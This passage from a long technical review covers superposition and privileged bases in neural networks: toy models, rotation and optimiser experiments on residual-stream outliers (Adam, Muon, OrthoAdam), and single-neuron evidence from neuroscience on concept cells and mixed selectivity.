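They trained this version with ten features and five neurons, running 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and keeping the one with the lowest loss. The features lined up with the neurons. At lower sparsity, neurons tended to carry one feature each. As sparsity rose, more neurons became polysemantic, carrying a few features at first and then more, and a single network could contain both kinds of neuron. Even with this mixing, each feature typically used a definite set of neurons.

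Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this experiment, which is that the network only has to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU hinders it. When they gave the hidden neurons a bias, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. They therefore switched to a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the direct solution takes two neurons per feature, and a network with three features and six neurons learned exactly that solution.

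With 100 features and only 40 neurons, each neuron again represented a single feature when the features were dense, and neurons became mixed when the features were sparse. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. An experimenter who looked only at such a neuron's strongest responses would think it represented only the primary feature.

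One recurring arrangement shows how a neuron shared by two features can still compute. Suppose the neuron receives features a and b with weights 2 and −½, and passes its output to the results for a and b with weights ½ and 2. If b is −1, the neuron outputs ½, which adds the correct 1 to b's result and only ¼ to a's. If a is 1, the neuron outputs 2, which adds the correct 1 to a's result but an unwanted 4 to b's. A second neuron cancels this error by strongly inhibiting b's result when a is 1, and the final ReLU removes any negative remainder.

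In these networks, the axes are privileged and superposition occurs at the same time.

### Why a unit can look mixed

Units can look mixed just because the axes are rotated, as the redness and roundness example showed. In superposition, the feature directions themselves overlap, and no rotation can change how much. The overlap is zero for redness and roundness in every orientation and 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition by Prieto and colleagues that requires overlapping directions and a single decoder that recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. This definition is hard to apply to a trained network because one must first find the features.

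A unit can also look mixed when it represents one broad concept that the observer has not recognised. A well-known neuron in the human brain responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred together in the sitcom *Friends*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that neurons represent several concepts at once, but a single concept, such as the show's cast, would explain the same responses. If that is the right description, the neuron already represents a single feature, and rotating the axes would only spread that feature over several units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reserves "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to unrelated features and distinguishes them from "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to many types of feature.

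Finally, Lecomte and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that units can become mixed by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Their toy model resembles the one above, but it has at least as many hidden units as features and penalises the absolute size of the weights. The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights at the same rate, while training to reconstruct the feature enlarges each weight in proportion to its size. The feature therefore tends to end up on whichever unit happened to have the largest weight for it at the start.

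With n features and m units, two features have the same favourite unit with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and training pushes one of them off the unit. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. Each of the roughly n²/2 pairs of features therefore has a 1/(2m) chance of sharing a unit, so the expected number of mixed units is about n²/(4m), or 16 for 256 features and 1,024 units. Simulations with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units matched this formula fairly well. Neural noise can play the same role as the penalty.

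This kind of mixing is different from a rotation of the axes, because two features at opposite ends of one axis overlap completely and no rotation can separate them. Starting training from better initial weights might separate them. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer report a way of initialising and training toy models that gives each neuron a single meaning, in some cases apparently without reducing performance.

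It is unclear how often such accidents happen in practice. In the simulations, each training input contained only one active feature. If two features on the same unit sometimes occurred together, they would cancel, and training would then favor separating them. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to the mixed units of a trained model. Cammarata doubts that superposition is the normal condition of language models, citing evidence that a later section examines.

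### Larger toy models and later proofs

Later theory has confirmed that sparse features can share dimensions, but the polygons look less general. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the original toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped the others, although all were statistically identical. Wider networks stored more, and at a critical width they stored all of them. For n features with E active on average, this width grows in proportion to E log(n/E), which here is about 265 before a constant factor. Both below and above the critical width, the networks stored more features than they had hidden units.

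Guo and colleagues reproduced these trends with a theory that treats the stored directions as nearly random and assumes they typically overlap only slightly. Pentagons and tetrahedra appear when there are only a few dimensions and a few active features.

Shi and colleagues explain why sparsity matters in a quadratic variant of the toy model from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). Features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if the ratio E[f⁴]/E[f²]² exceeds 3, its value for a Gaussian variable. Here E[·] denotes an average and f is a feature with a mean of zero. A feature that equals 1 or −1 with total probability p, and is otherwise zero, has a ratio of p/p² = 1/p. Such features can therefore share dimensions only when p is below one third. When p is higher, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

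Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove conditions under which the toy model's readout works. They consider features that are either 0 or 1 and require only that the output be positive for exactly the active ones. For suitable directions in a layer of d units, a small negative bias achieves this with high probability for random sets of up to about d/log n active features. A guarantee for every possible set holds only up to the order of √d active features. In the worst sets, the active features' overlaps add up on the same inactive feature, as those of features 1 and 3 do in the pentagon.

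Guo and colleagues' simulations and the guarantee for random sets assume that features occur independently. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations changed how features were arranged. Features that often occurred together had orthogonal directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there wasn't, while features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. The original experiments also used unlimited training data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) set out to remove that restriction in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*.

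### Computing with shared neurons

Storing a feature is easier than computing a new one. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must compute the logical AND of every pair of m features. One neuron can compute the AND of one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both features are present. For 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair takes 499,500 neurons.

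Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features in a pair reads out the AND of that pair. Other pairs activate some of these neurons too, but rarely if the features are sparse. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m if each feature has its own input axis, and roughly as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

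Every neuron in this construction responds to many features, which neuroscientists would describe as non-linear mixed selectivity. A mixed unit can still have a precise function, because each neuron applies its threshold to one particular subset of features. The native axes are therefore essential, since a rotation before the ReLU would scramble these subsets.

The savings are asymptotic. The proof involves log m raised to the eighth power, and Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ of a million is about 25 billion. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide random layer allows a linear readout of all the ANDs, so finding an AND in a trained network's activity doesn't prove that training put it there or that later layers use it.

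Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, computing k features takes at least on the order of √(k log k) neurons, whereas storing them can take as few as log k. For a million features, these are about 3,700 and 14 neurons, before constant factors. The lower limit on computation applies to a network design that must be able to perform any task in the class, given suitable weights. A single fixed task can need fewer neurons, so the construction for all pairs does not contradict the limit.

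It is less clear when training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about networks with 50 neurons that learn to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) obtained a lower loss than a network would get by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, and concluded that the neurons were computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the design had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without that mixture.

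Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained the network on the clean target. With squared error, it again handled half of the features and dropped the others, although Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network had shared its neurons among features under the same kind of loss. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, the network handled all the features. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the network's largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

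## Training experiments that change or rotate the axes

In theory, the non-linearity fixes the axes of a ReLU layer, while the residual stream of a transformer could have any axes. Researchers have tested which axes training produces in practice, and how much they matter, by rotating layers and retraining the rest, changing the optimiser, and pushing networks towards axes they would not otherwise have developed.

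### Rotated layers in image classifiers

Brown and colleagues began with a small convolutional network that classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's activity just before the non-linearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They repeated this with the second layer and continued through the network. The error grew as they rotated deeper layers. For comparison, they trained networks whose early layers kept their random starting weights, and the errors were about as large.

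A rotation before the non-linearity preserves every distance and angle the layer has learned, yet the rotated layers were hardly more useful than untrained ones. Rotating and freezing only one layer also raised the error significantly, especially when it was a deeper layer.

The result depends on freezing the rotated layer. If the layer had remained trainable, its weights could have changed from W to QᵀW, cancelling the rotation. The experiment therefore shows that a trained layer's directions must line up suitably with its units, but many different alignments could meet this requirement.

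A second experiment suggests that there are. Brown and colleagues took pairs of networks with different random starting weights and matched their units one to one, using the pairing p that gave the highest total covariance:

maxₚ Σᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Yₚ₍ᵢ₎).

Here Xᵢ is the activity of unit i in one network and Yₚ₍ᵢ₎ is the activity of its partner in the other. A score near 1 would mean the networks had nearly the same axes. The score stayed almost constant, and far below 1, as the networks' width increased up to 32-fold. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks scored higher than two trained ones, so training generally made the units of different networks less alike.

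This contradicts a common reading of some earlier experiments, that the networks are nearly the same apart from the order of their units. In wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, one can reorder the units of one network to match another's, average the two sets of weights, and lose little accuracy. Much of this effect occurs because wide networks tolerate noise better. Brown and colleagues found that averaging a trained network with a random one also does less damage at greater widths.

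The axes of different networks became more similar when the networks shared early layers. Brown and colleagues copied the first few blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Sharing two blocks substantially raised the matching score in both a modern convolutional design and vision transformers. Both designs have a residual stream, which may carry the axes of the frozen blocks to the later ones.

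Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 while either maximising or minimising the alignment between one layer's axes and those of the same layer in a reference network. The aligned networks were more accurate for every layer tested, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that non-linearities like the ReLU may make some axes better for performance in brains too, which could help explain why different people's visual areas have similar selective responses to faces, places and food.

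But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. The alignment score reflects similarity between whole populations as well as between units, so networks that training pushed away from the reference may also have lost useful geometry. Networks trained normally from different random weights are accurate even though their units match poorly, which suggests that a mismatch is not harmful in itself.

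### Outliers in the residual stream

Some coordinates of the residual stream take unusually large values, although the stream has no non-linearity that could explain this. Anthropic's researchers studied this in a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would point in a random direction and contribute only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its size to a typical coordinate.

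Counting outliers requires an arbitrary threshold, so the researchers also measured kurtosis. The kurtosis of a token's activity vector is the average fourth power of its coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by their squared variance. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a Gaussian distribution, and so do the coordinates of a sum of many such directions. If the axes are arbitrary, kurtosis should therefore be 3, the Gaussian value.

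One large coordinate is enough to change this. If 999 coordinates are 1 or −1 and one is 30, the kurtosis is about 224. A random rotation spreads the 30 over all the coordinates, adding or subtracting about 0.95 at a typical one, and the kurtosis drops to about 3. In the real model, the kurtosis was also far above 3 until the researchers rotated the activity at random. But the test detects a few extreme coordinates much more easily than a modest preference spread across all of them, and it does not show whether any coordinate has a meaning.

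The researchers then tested possible causes of the outliers. LayerNorm was one candidate because it subtracts the mean and gives each coordinate its own gain. Replacing it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates did not affect performance, and the outliers were at least as pronounced as before.

Rounding error was another possible reason for features to align with coordinates. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one loses digits, and keeping large features on separate coordinates could reduce this error. But rotating the whole trained model changed its loss by much less than retraining it from different starting weights would.

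They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, one with the same rotation everywhere and the other with a different rotation for every read and write. Both trained essentially as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. In the model with one shared rotation, the outliers reappeared when the activity was rotated back into the layers' axes. With independent rotations, only slight traces remained. The outliers therefore seem to build up when all the layers use the same axes and add to the same coordinates, but the model does not need them to perform well.

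The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Anthropic's researchers did not claim to have proven this, because they had not trained a model without Adam.

### How Adam singles out the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network by repeatedly subtracting ηg from its parameters w, where g is the gradient and η is a small step size. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and subtracts ηm/√v. On the first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

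Suppose there are two parameters, the gradient is (3, 1) and η is 0.1. SGD changes the parameters by (−0.3, −0.1), and Adam's first step changes them by (−0.1, −0.1). If we describe the same problem in axes turned by 45 degrees, using the matrix Q from the redness and roundness example, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). SGD takes the step (−0.14, −0.28), which is (−0.3, −0.1) again when turned back into the original axes. Both gradient entries are still positive, so Adam takes the step (−0.1, −0.1) in the new axes. Turned back, this is (−0.14, 0), so Adam now changes only the first parameter, although the problem is the same.

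Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give the general proof for SGD. Rotating the parameters by R also rotates the gradient by R, and

Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg),

so SGD follows the same path in any axes. Adam's separate division for each parameter breaks this equality.

Maes and colleagues tested how much the axes matter by having Adam compute its updates in a rotated parameter space and then rotating the updates back. Randomly rotating all the parameters together slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and by 96% for a small vision transformer, but hardly affected ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The standard axes therefore help Adam train transformers, but they are not the best available. GPT-2 trained faster in axes that they derived from the singular vectors of each layer's gradient matrix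 and updated every 200 steps.

These rotations act on weights, and the largest of them mix weights from different layers. Rotating the residual stream is much more limited, because it mixes only the weights that lead from the stream into a single unit, or from a single unit back to the stream. Maes and colleagues found that separately rotating the weights into each unit did not slow training. Their slowdown figures therefore do not measure the effect on training of rotating the stream, which was negligible in Anthropic's experiments.

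An axis-dependent optimiser does not necessarily produce large outliers, but Adam's scaling helps explain why they last. If a weight's gradient is tiny but always has the same sign, m/√v stays close to 1 or −1, and Adam takes nearly full-sized steps. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) measured this in Pythia-410m, an open language model with published training checkpoints. The raw gradient's pull towards maintaining the largest coordinates was only around 0.0001, against a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01, so decay should have shrunk them. After Adam's rescaling, the pull exceeded the decay for these coordinates but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones.

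### Training without Adam

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum, whose updates do not depend on the choice of axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. They trained both models to the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps with SGD, so the difference was not simply due to weaker training.

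Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also scales each parameter separately, and about 3 with SGD. They then built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's scaling in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. This keeps Adam's adaptive steps but scales along different axes from the model's own. Together with a change to the softmax in attention, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 1,657 to 3.1 without making its predictions worse.

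Replacing Adam is not always enough. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Muon, an optimiser that treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. If the gradient G has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ. Rotating G to QG changes the update to QUVᵀ, so the update rotates with the axes.

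In Park and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter models, training with Adam gave an excess kurtosis of 1,819. Using Muon for everything except the embeddings, which Adam still trained, reduced it only to 1,575. Using Muon for the embeddings as well reduced it to 361. Park and colleagues also changed the architecture by replacing the separate normalisation gains with a single one and adding trainable matrices next to the embeddings to spread out large values. Combining Muon with either change left an excess kurtosis of at least 67, but combining it with both reduced it to 0.04. This combination also kept a model free of outliers through training on a trillion tokens, with only 2% more training time.

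The outliers survived when Anthropic's researchers removed the separate gains but kept Adam, and also when Park and colleagues removed Adam but kept the separate gains. So it seems that several operations on individual coordinates, including Adam, can each sustain the outliers, although Adam alone accounts for the effect in the smaller models.

Changing the optimiser late in training may also have little effect. One guess, made in reply to a reader of Caples and Neuhaus's work, is that a model would keep its special axes after a switch from Adam to SGD, because SGD is not biased against them. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Muon, in which large outliers remained after Muon was used to fine-tune a vision model trained with a version of Adam.

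Chavan and colleagues also compared three successive vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and found larger outliers in the more extensively trained ones. In SigLIP2, three singular components of the preceding weight matrix produced at least 95% of the largest activation in two of the three layers they examined. They attribute the outliers to prolonged training with Adam, but the comparison is not a controlled test of the optimiser. Large singular values also can't explain why the outliers line up with units, because rotating a layer's output spreads a large activation over many coordinates without changing the singular values of the layer's weight matrix.

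### Whether the outlier coordinates mean anything

Outliers could be useless by-products of optimisation, or the model's performance could depend on them. The evidence conflicts partly because there are two kinds of outlier. A few coordinates are large at every token, while others reach far more extreme values, called massive activations, at only a few tokens, usually including the first.

In Kaul and colleagues' 130-million-parameter model, the OrthoAdam optimiser alone cut the average kurtosis from 142 to 20 at later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 at the first token. The first-token figure fell to 10 only when they also changed the softmax so that a head's attention weights could sum to less than 1. With the usual softmax, the weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

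*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP layer writes them into the residual stream, and a late one writes nearly opposite values that cancel them. The affected coordinates all respond to almost the same direction in the MLP layer's input, so they spike together in nearly fixed ratios. After normalisation, the result is an almost constant vector, which later layers can use like an extra parameter of the model. But Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse at predicting text.

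Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that massive activations serve a function. He split the residual stream in two, with a scratch stream that layers could overwrite and a protected stream from which the model produced its answer. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, the protected stream still developed an outlier concentrated on the first token, which it should not have done if massive activations existed only because one stream had to do both jobs. Penalising writes to the protected stream more heavily made the outlier more persistent.

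This is weaker evidence that a model needs the outlier. In Vemula's comparison, normalising the queries and keys of an ordinary 290-million-parameter model reduced its largest coordinate from 28 times the median to 7 times and removed the concentration on the first token, while leaving the loss about the same. The rebuilt outlier was on the same coordinate in both streams, which is not surprising because the map from one to the other was initialised as the identity.

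The vector at the first token may be useful even if its alignment with particular coordinates is not. The spiking coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so a massive activation is essentially one direction with a few large components. QuaRot shows that a rotation can spread such a direction over many coordinates without changing the output.

McClendon and colleagues' measurements support this. Three versions of Pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds, shared none of their three largest coordinates. In the version they followed most closely, the final top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Partway through training, removing any one of them reduced attention to the first token by at most 0.015, while removing all three reduced it by 0.08. The gradient at the first token depended on the overall size of its activity vector rather than on the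 largest coordinate.

Which coordinates become outliers therefore seems to be a by-product of optimisation, even where the activity on them is useful. Kaul and colleagues also doubt that these coordinates represent meaningful features of the input, since the same ones are large whatever the text. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with outlier coordinates, which hints otherwise, but they give no details.

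### Choosing a basis in advance

If the axes of the residual stream are mostly an accident of training, one should be able to replace them without harming the model. Oskin tested this in 12-layer models with 125 million parameters by inserting a fixed rotation into the stream halfway through the layers and adding a training penalty. The penalty kept the lower layers' activity perpendicular to the output directions and pointed the upper layers' activity towards them.

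Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality as ordinary ones. Eight of the rotations mixed all the coordinates, and five only swapped coordinates in pairs and flipped signs. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage averaged 26.3% (ranging from 22.6% to 28.7%), compared with 26.6% for ordinary models. These figures exclude two further runs with a rotation, one that failed and one that was stopped early, and four of the nine ordinary models, which failed to train properly.

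Theory predicts much of this result. The lower layers could compensate for the inserted rotation by representing everything in rotated axes, and the only obstacles are LayerNorm's mean subtraction and the use of one embedding matrix for both input and output. The experiment also shows that training finds an equally good solution.

Models trained on the same task can also develop unrelated internal axes without any inserted rotation. Oskin aligned two ordinary models, trained from different seeds, by their output directions and compared the orientations of their intermediate concepts. These differed by 89.7 degrees on average, about the same as the 91.4 degrees for a random orientation. Repeating the measurement within a single model gave about 20 degrees, so noise in the method does not explain the difference.

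Oskin then drew a random orthogonal basis before each run and penalised correlations between the lower layers' coordinates in that basis. Seven of the eight models trained successfully, and all seven adopted the basis. The total squared size of the remaining correlations was 3 to 28 times smaller in it than in other bases, depending on the run and layer. Accuracy on the word-prediction test was 26.5%, though perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose from 19.1 to 19.5.

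Oskin proposes that developers could use this freedom to give models a basis chosen for interpretability. His penalty does not achieve that by itself, because it makes coordinates uncorrelated without giving any of them a recognisable meaning. In the 45-degree example, if redness and roundness are independent and equally variable, the two mixed units are uncorrelated as well. All of his models had the same architecture and training text and were very small by current standards, so we don't yet know whether prescribing a basis would have as little downside in large models.

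## Recordings from single neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists cannot rotate the axes of a brain and retrain it, so they have to judge from recordings whether single neurons are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. An electrode picks up the brief voltage spikes of the neurons near its tip. Researchers usually measure a neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes per second, while an animal looks at an image or performs a task.

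### Neurons with recognisable meanings

The classic evidence comes from primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began to find neurons there that fire most for a bar or edge at a particular orientation. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the traditional view that such a neuron is a feature detector, which fires faster the more an image resembles its preferred pattern and stays nearly silent otherwise. For many V1 neurons, the preferred pattern is a small patch of stripes.

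Macaques also have face cells, neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. These cells are concentrated in patches of the inferotemporal cortex, a region that supports object recognition. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that only slightly more than half of the neurons in two of these patches met their criterion for preferring faces.

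Quiroga and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from patients with epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron there, the Jennifer Aniston neuron mentioned earlier, responded to several different photographs of her but hardly at all to most other people, animals or buildings. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells because their responses depend on who or what the picture shows rather than on how it looks.

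These claims rest on few stimuli. Each patient first saw only about 90 pictures, and later saw more views of the people and things that had produced a response. Suppose a neuron responds to 50 of the 10,000 concepts that a person knows. In a session with 100 unrelated pictures, it has a 61% chance of responding to none of them, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one and a 9% chance of responding to more. Among neurons of this kind that respond at all, about three quarters would appear to respond to only one concept, although each responds to 50.

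Researchers may also have noticed specialised neurons more easily than other neurons. Studies that report them typically used a single electrode lowered into the brain. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the statistician Liam Paninski notes that this method can miss quieter neighbouring neurons that respond to a range of stimuli.

### Matching face cells to the units of a network

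*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) tested what face cells encode without having to specify it first. The study used a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent units, and reconstructs the image from them. A penalty, whose strength is β, pushes the latent units towards independence. As a result, a single unit often controls one recognisable property, such as age, hairstyle or whether the face is smiling.

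The data came from 159 neurons in a face patch called AM, recorded while monkeys viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. Higgins and colleagues trained the network on the same photographs and then predicted each neuron's firing rate from all the latent units, using a form of regression that favours few non-zero weights. A neuron's alignment score was close to 1 if one latent unit received nearly all the weight, and low if the weight was spread evenly.

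On average, the β-VAE scored as high as equally small groups of real neurons did when they were compared with the whole recorded population. The other models, including image classifiers, principal component analysis and a hand-built model of faces, scored much lower. Across 400 versions of the β-VAE, the ones that separated the properties of faces better also matched the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96.

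In the most important comparison for the question of axes, linear mixtures of the neurons replaced the neurons themselves, and the scores fell almost to the level of randomly weighted models. This suggests that AM's native axes are privileged, at least for faces, although the comparison isn't quite a random-rotation control because a linear mixture can also change distances. A later section discusses the search by Khosla and colleagues for convergent axes in different brains.

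The units' meanings are less clear than the alignment. When 300 people chose a label for each of the network's 11 active units from 17 options, on average 32% chose the most popular label, with a range of 11% to 71%, compared with 12% expected by chance. Several neurons also tended to have similar tuning, so the match is closer to a few neurons per property than to one.

### Mixed selectivity and the XOR problem

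Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory, are often harder to label. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed 237 prefrontal neurons recorded while monkeys performed a memory task. On each trial, a monkey saw two of four objects in sequence. After a delay, it had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it by looking at the objects in the right order. With 12 possible sequences and two versions of the task, there were 24 conditions.

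Many neurons responded to combinations of these variables, such as a particular object in one position in only one version of the task. Rigotti and colleagues could still decode each aspect of the task from the population, even after they had eliminated single neurons' selectivity for that aspect. They argue that non-linear mixing helps the brain because later neurons can compute many more functions with a simple weighted sum.

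A small example shows why. Let a be 1 for one object and −1 for another, and let b be 1 under one rule and −1 under a different rule. The animal should look left when a and b differ and right when they match. This is the exclusive-or function, or XOR. If one neuron carries a and another carries b, a linear readout is

y = w₁a + w₂b + c,

and it should be positive when the animal has to look left. The two conditions in which a and b differ give w₁ − w₂ + c and −w₁ + w₂ + c. Both must be positive, and they add up to 2c, so c has to be positive. The two conditions in which a and b match give w₁ + w₂ + c and −w₁ − w₂ + c. Both must be negative, and they also add up to 2c, so c has to be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both requirements.

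Adding a neuron that computes the product ab solves the problem, since −ab is 1 when a and b differ and −1 when they match. A ReLU neuron that computes logical AND, r = ReLU(a + b − 1), also works, because the readout 1 + a + b − 4r gives the correct answer in all four conditions.

Linear mixing would not have helped. List each neuron's responses to the conditions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The pure neurons have the lists

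a: (1, 1, −1, −1) and b: (1, −1, 1, −1).

A neuron that carries 2a + 3b responds to the four conditions with (5, −1, 1, −5), a weighted sum of the lists for a and b. The responses of a population of such neurons lie in one plane, however many neurons it contains. A neuron that carries ab responds with (1, −1, −1, 1), which is not a weighted sum of the lists for a and b, so it adds a third dimension. With k two-valued variables, pure neurons and their linear mixtures give at most k dimensions, while non-linear mixtures can give up to 2ᵏ − 1. For four variables, the limits are 4 and 15.

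Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of the prefrontal population by counting the ways a linear readout could divide the conditions into two groups. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to divide 24 conditions, and a population with the maximum dimensionality supports all of them. The recorded population came close to the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly, but its dimensionality fell sharply on error trials. The identity of the objects could still be decoded on those trials, so the monkeys didn't seem to have simply forgotten them. This links non-linear mixing to successful behaviour, though the correlation doesn't prove that the drop in dimensionality caused the errors.

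Later studies disagree about how common such mixing is. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* concludes that purely linear mixing is a marginal finding in recordings. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited non-linear selectivity in both areas it compared. The prefrontal cortex also contains pure neurons. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found that, as monkeys compared numbers, some neurons responded only to the number or only to the decision, while others combined the two.

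Measuring dimensionality can't establish whether the native axes are special, because a rotation doesn't change it. For example, four neurons might each respond to just one of the four combinations of a and b. An experimenter would call them specialists, yet a linear readout can compute XOR from them, and their dimensionality is as high as it can be. After a random rotation, each neuron would respond to several combinations, but the four together would support the same readouts. The prefrontal results therefore show that the population contains non-linear mixtures of the variables, but not whether it matters which neuron carries which mixture.

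### Random mixtures or types of neuron

One way to investigate this is to test whether neurons come in types. Each neuron's average responses to the M conditions form a vector, its response profile. Neurons of the same type have profiles that point in nearly the same direction, whereas the profiles spread out if each neuron mixes the variables with its own random weights.

In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) developed a test of whether neurons fall into distinct types. They recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in decisions, while rats judged whether a series of clicks or flashes was fast or slow. They reduced the neurons' response profiles to a few dimensions, measured the angles between each profile and its nearest neighbours, and compared these angles with those among random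 vectors. If every profile exactly matched one of a few types, the angles would be zero. For 100 random directions in eight dimensions, the nearest neighbour is typically about 39 degrees away. The parietal neurons' profiles were no closer together than random vectors, so Raposo and colleagues concluded that the population had no distinct types.

A later version of the test draws the random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real profiles, because a population usually responds more to some variables than to others. This null hypothesis amounts to saying that the population has no preferred axes. To see why, stack the profiles into a matrix R with one row rᵢ per neuron. Rotating the axes turns R into QR, and the profile of the new unit i is

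r′ᵢ = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼrⱼ.

Suppose that the original rows are independent draws from a Gaussian with a mean of zero and covariance C. The new rows are Gaussian as well, and the covariance between rows i and k is

Σⱼ QᵢⱼQₖⱼC,

which equals C if i = k and zero otherwise, because the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. The rotated units are therefore independent draws from the same distribution as the original neurons, and no statistical test could tell one set of axes from the other. The converse holds too. By a classical theorem usually credited to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which independent neurons look the same after every rotation. If the mean profile isn't zero, the argument covers only rotations that leave the all-equal direction unchanged, as with LayerNorm.

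Matching the mean and covariance also approximately preserves the representational geometry, because together they determine the average dot products between the population's responses to different conditions. So the angle test compares real neurons with imaginary ones that have nearly the same geometry but arbitrary axes.

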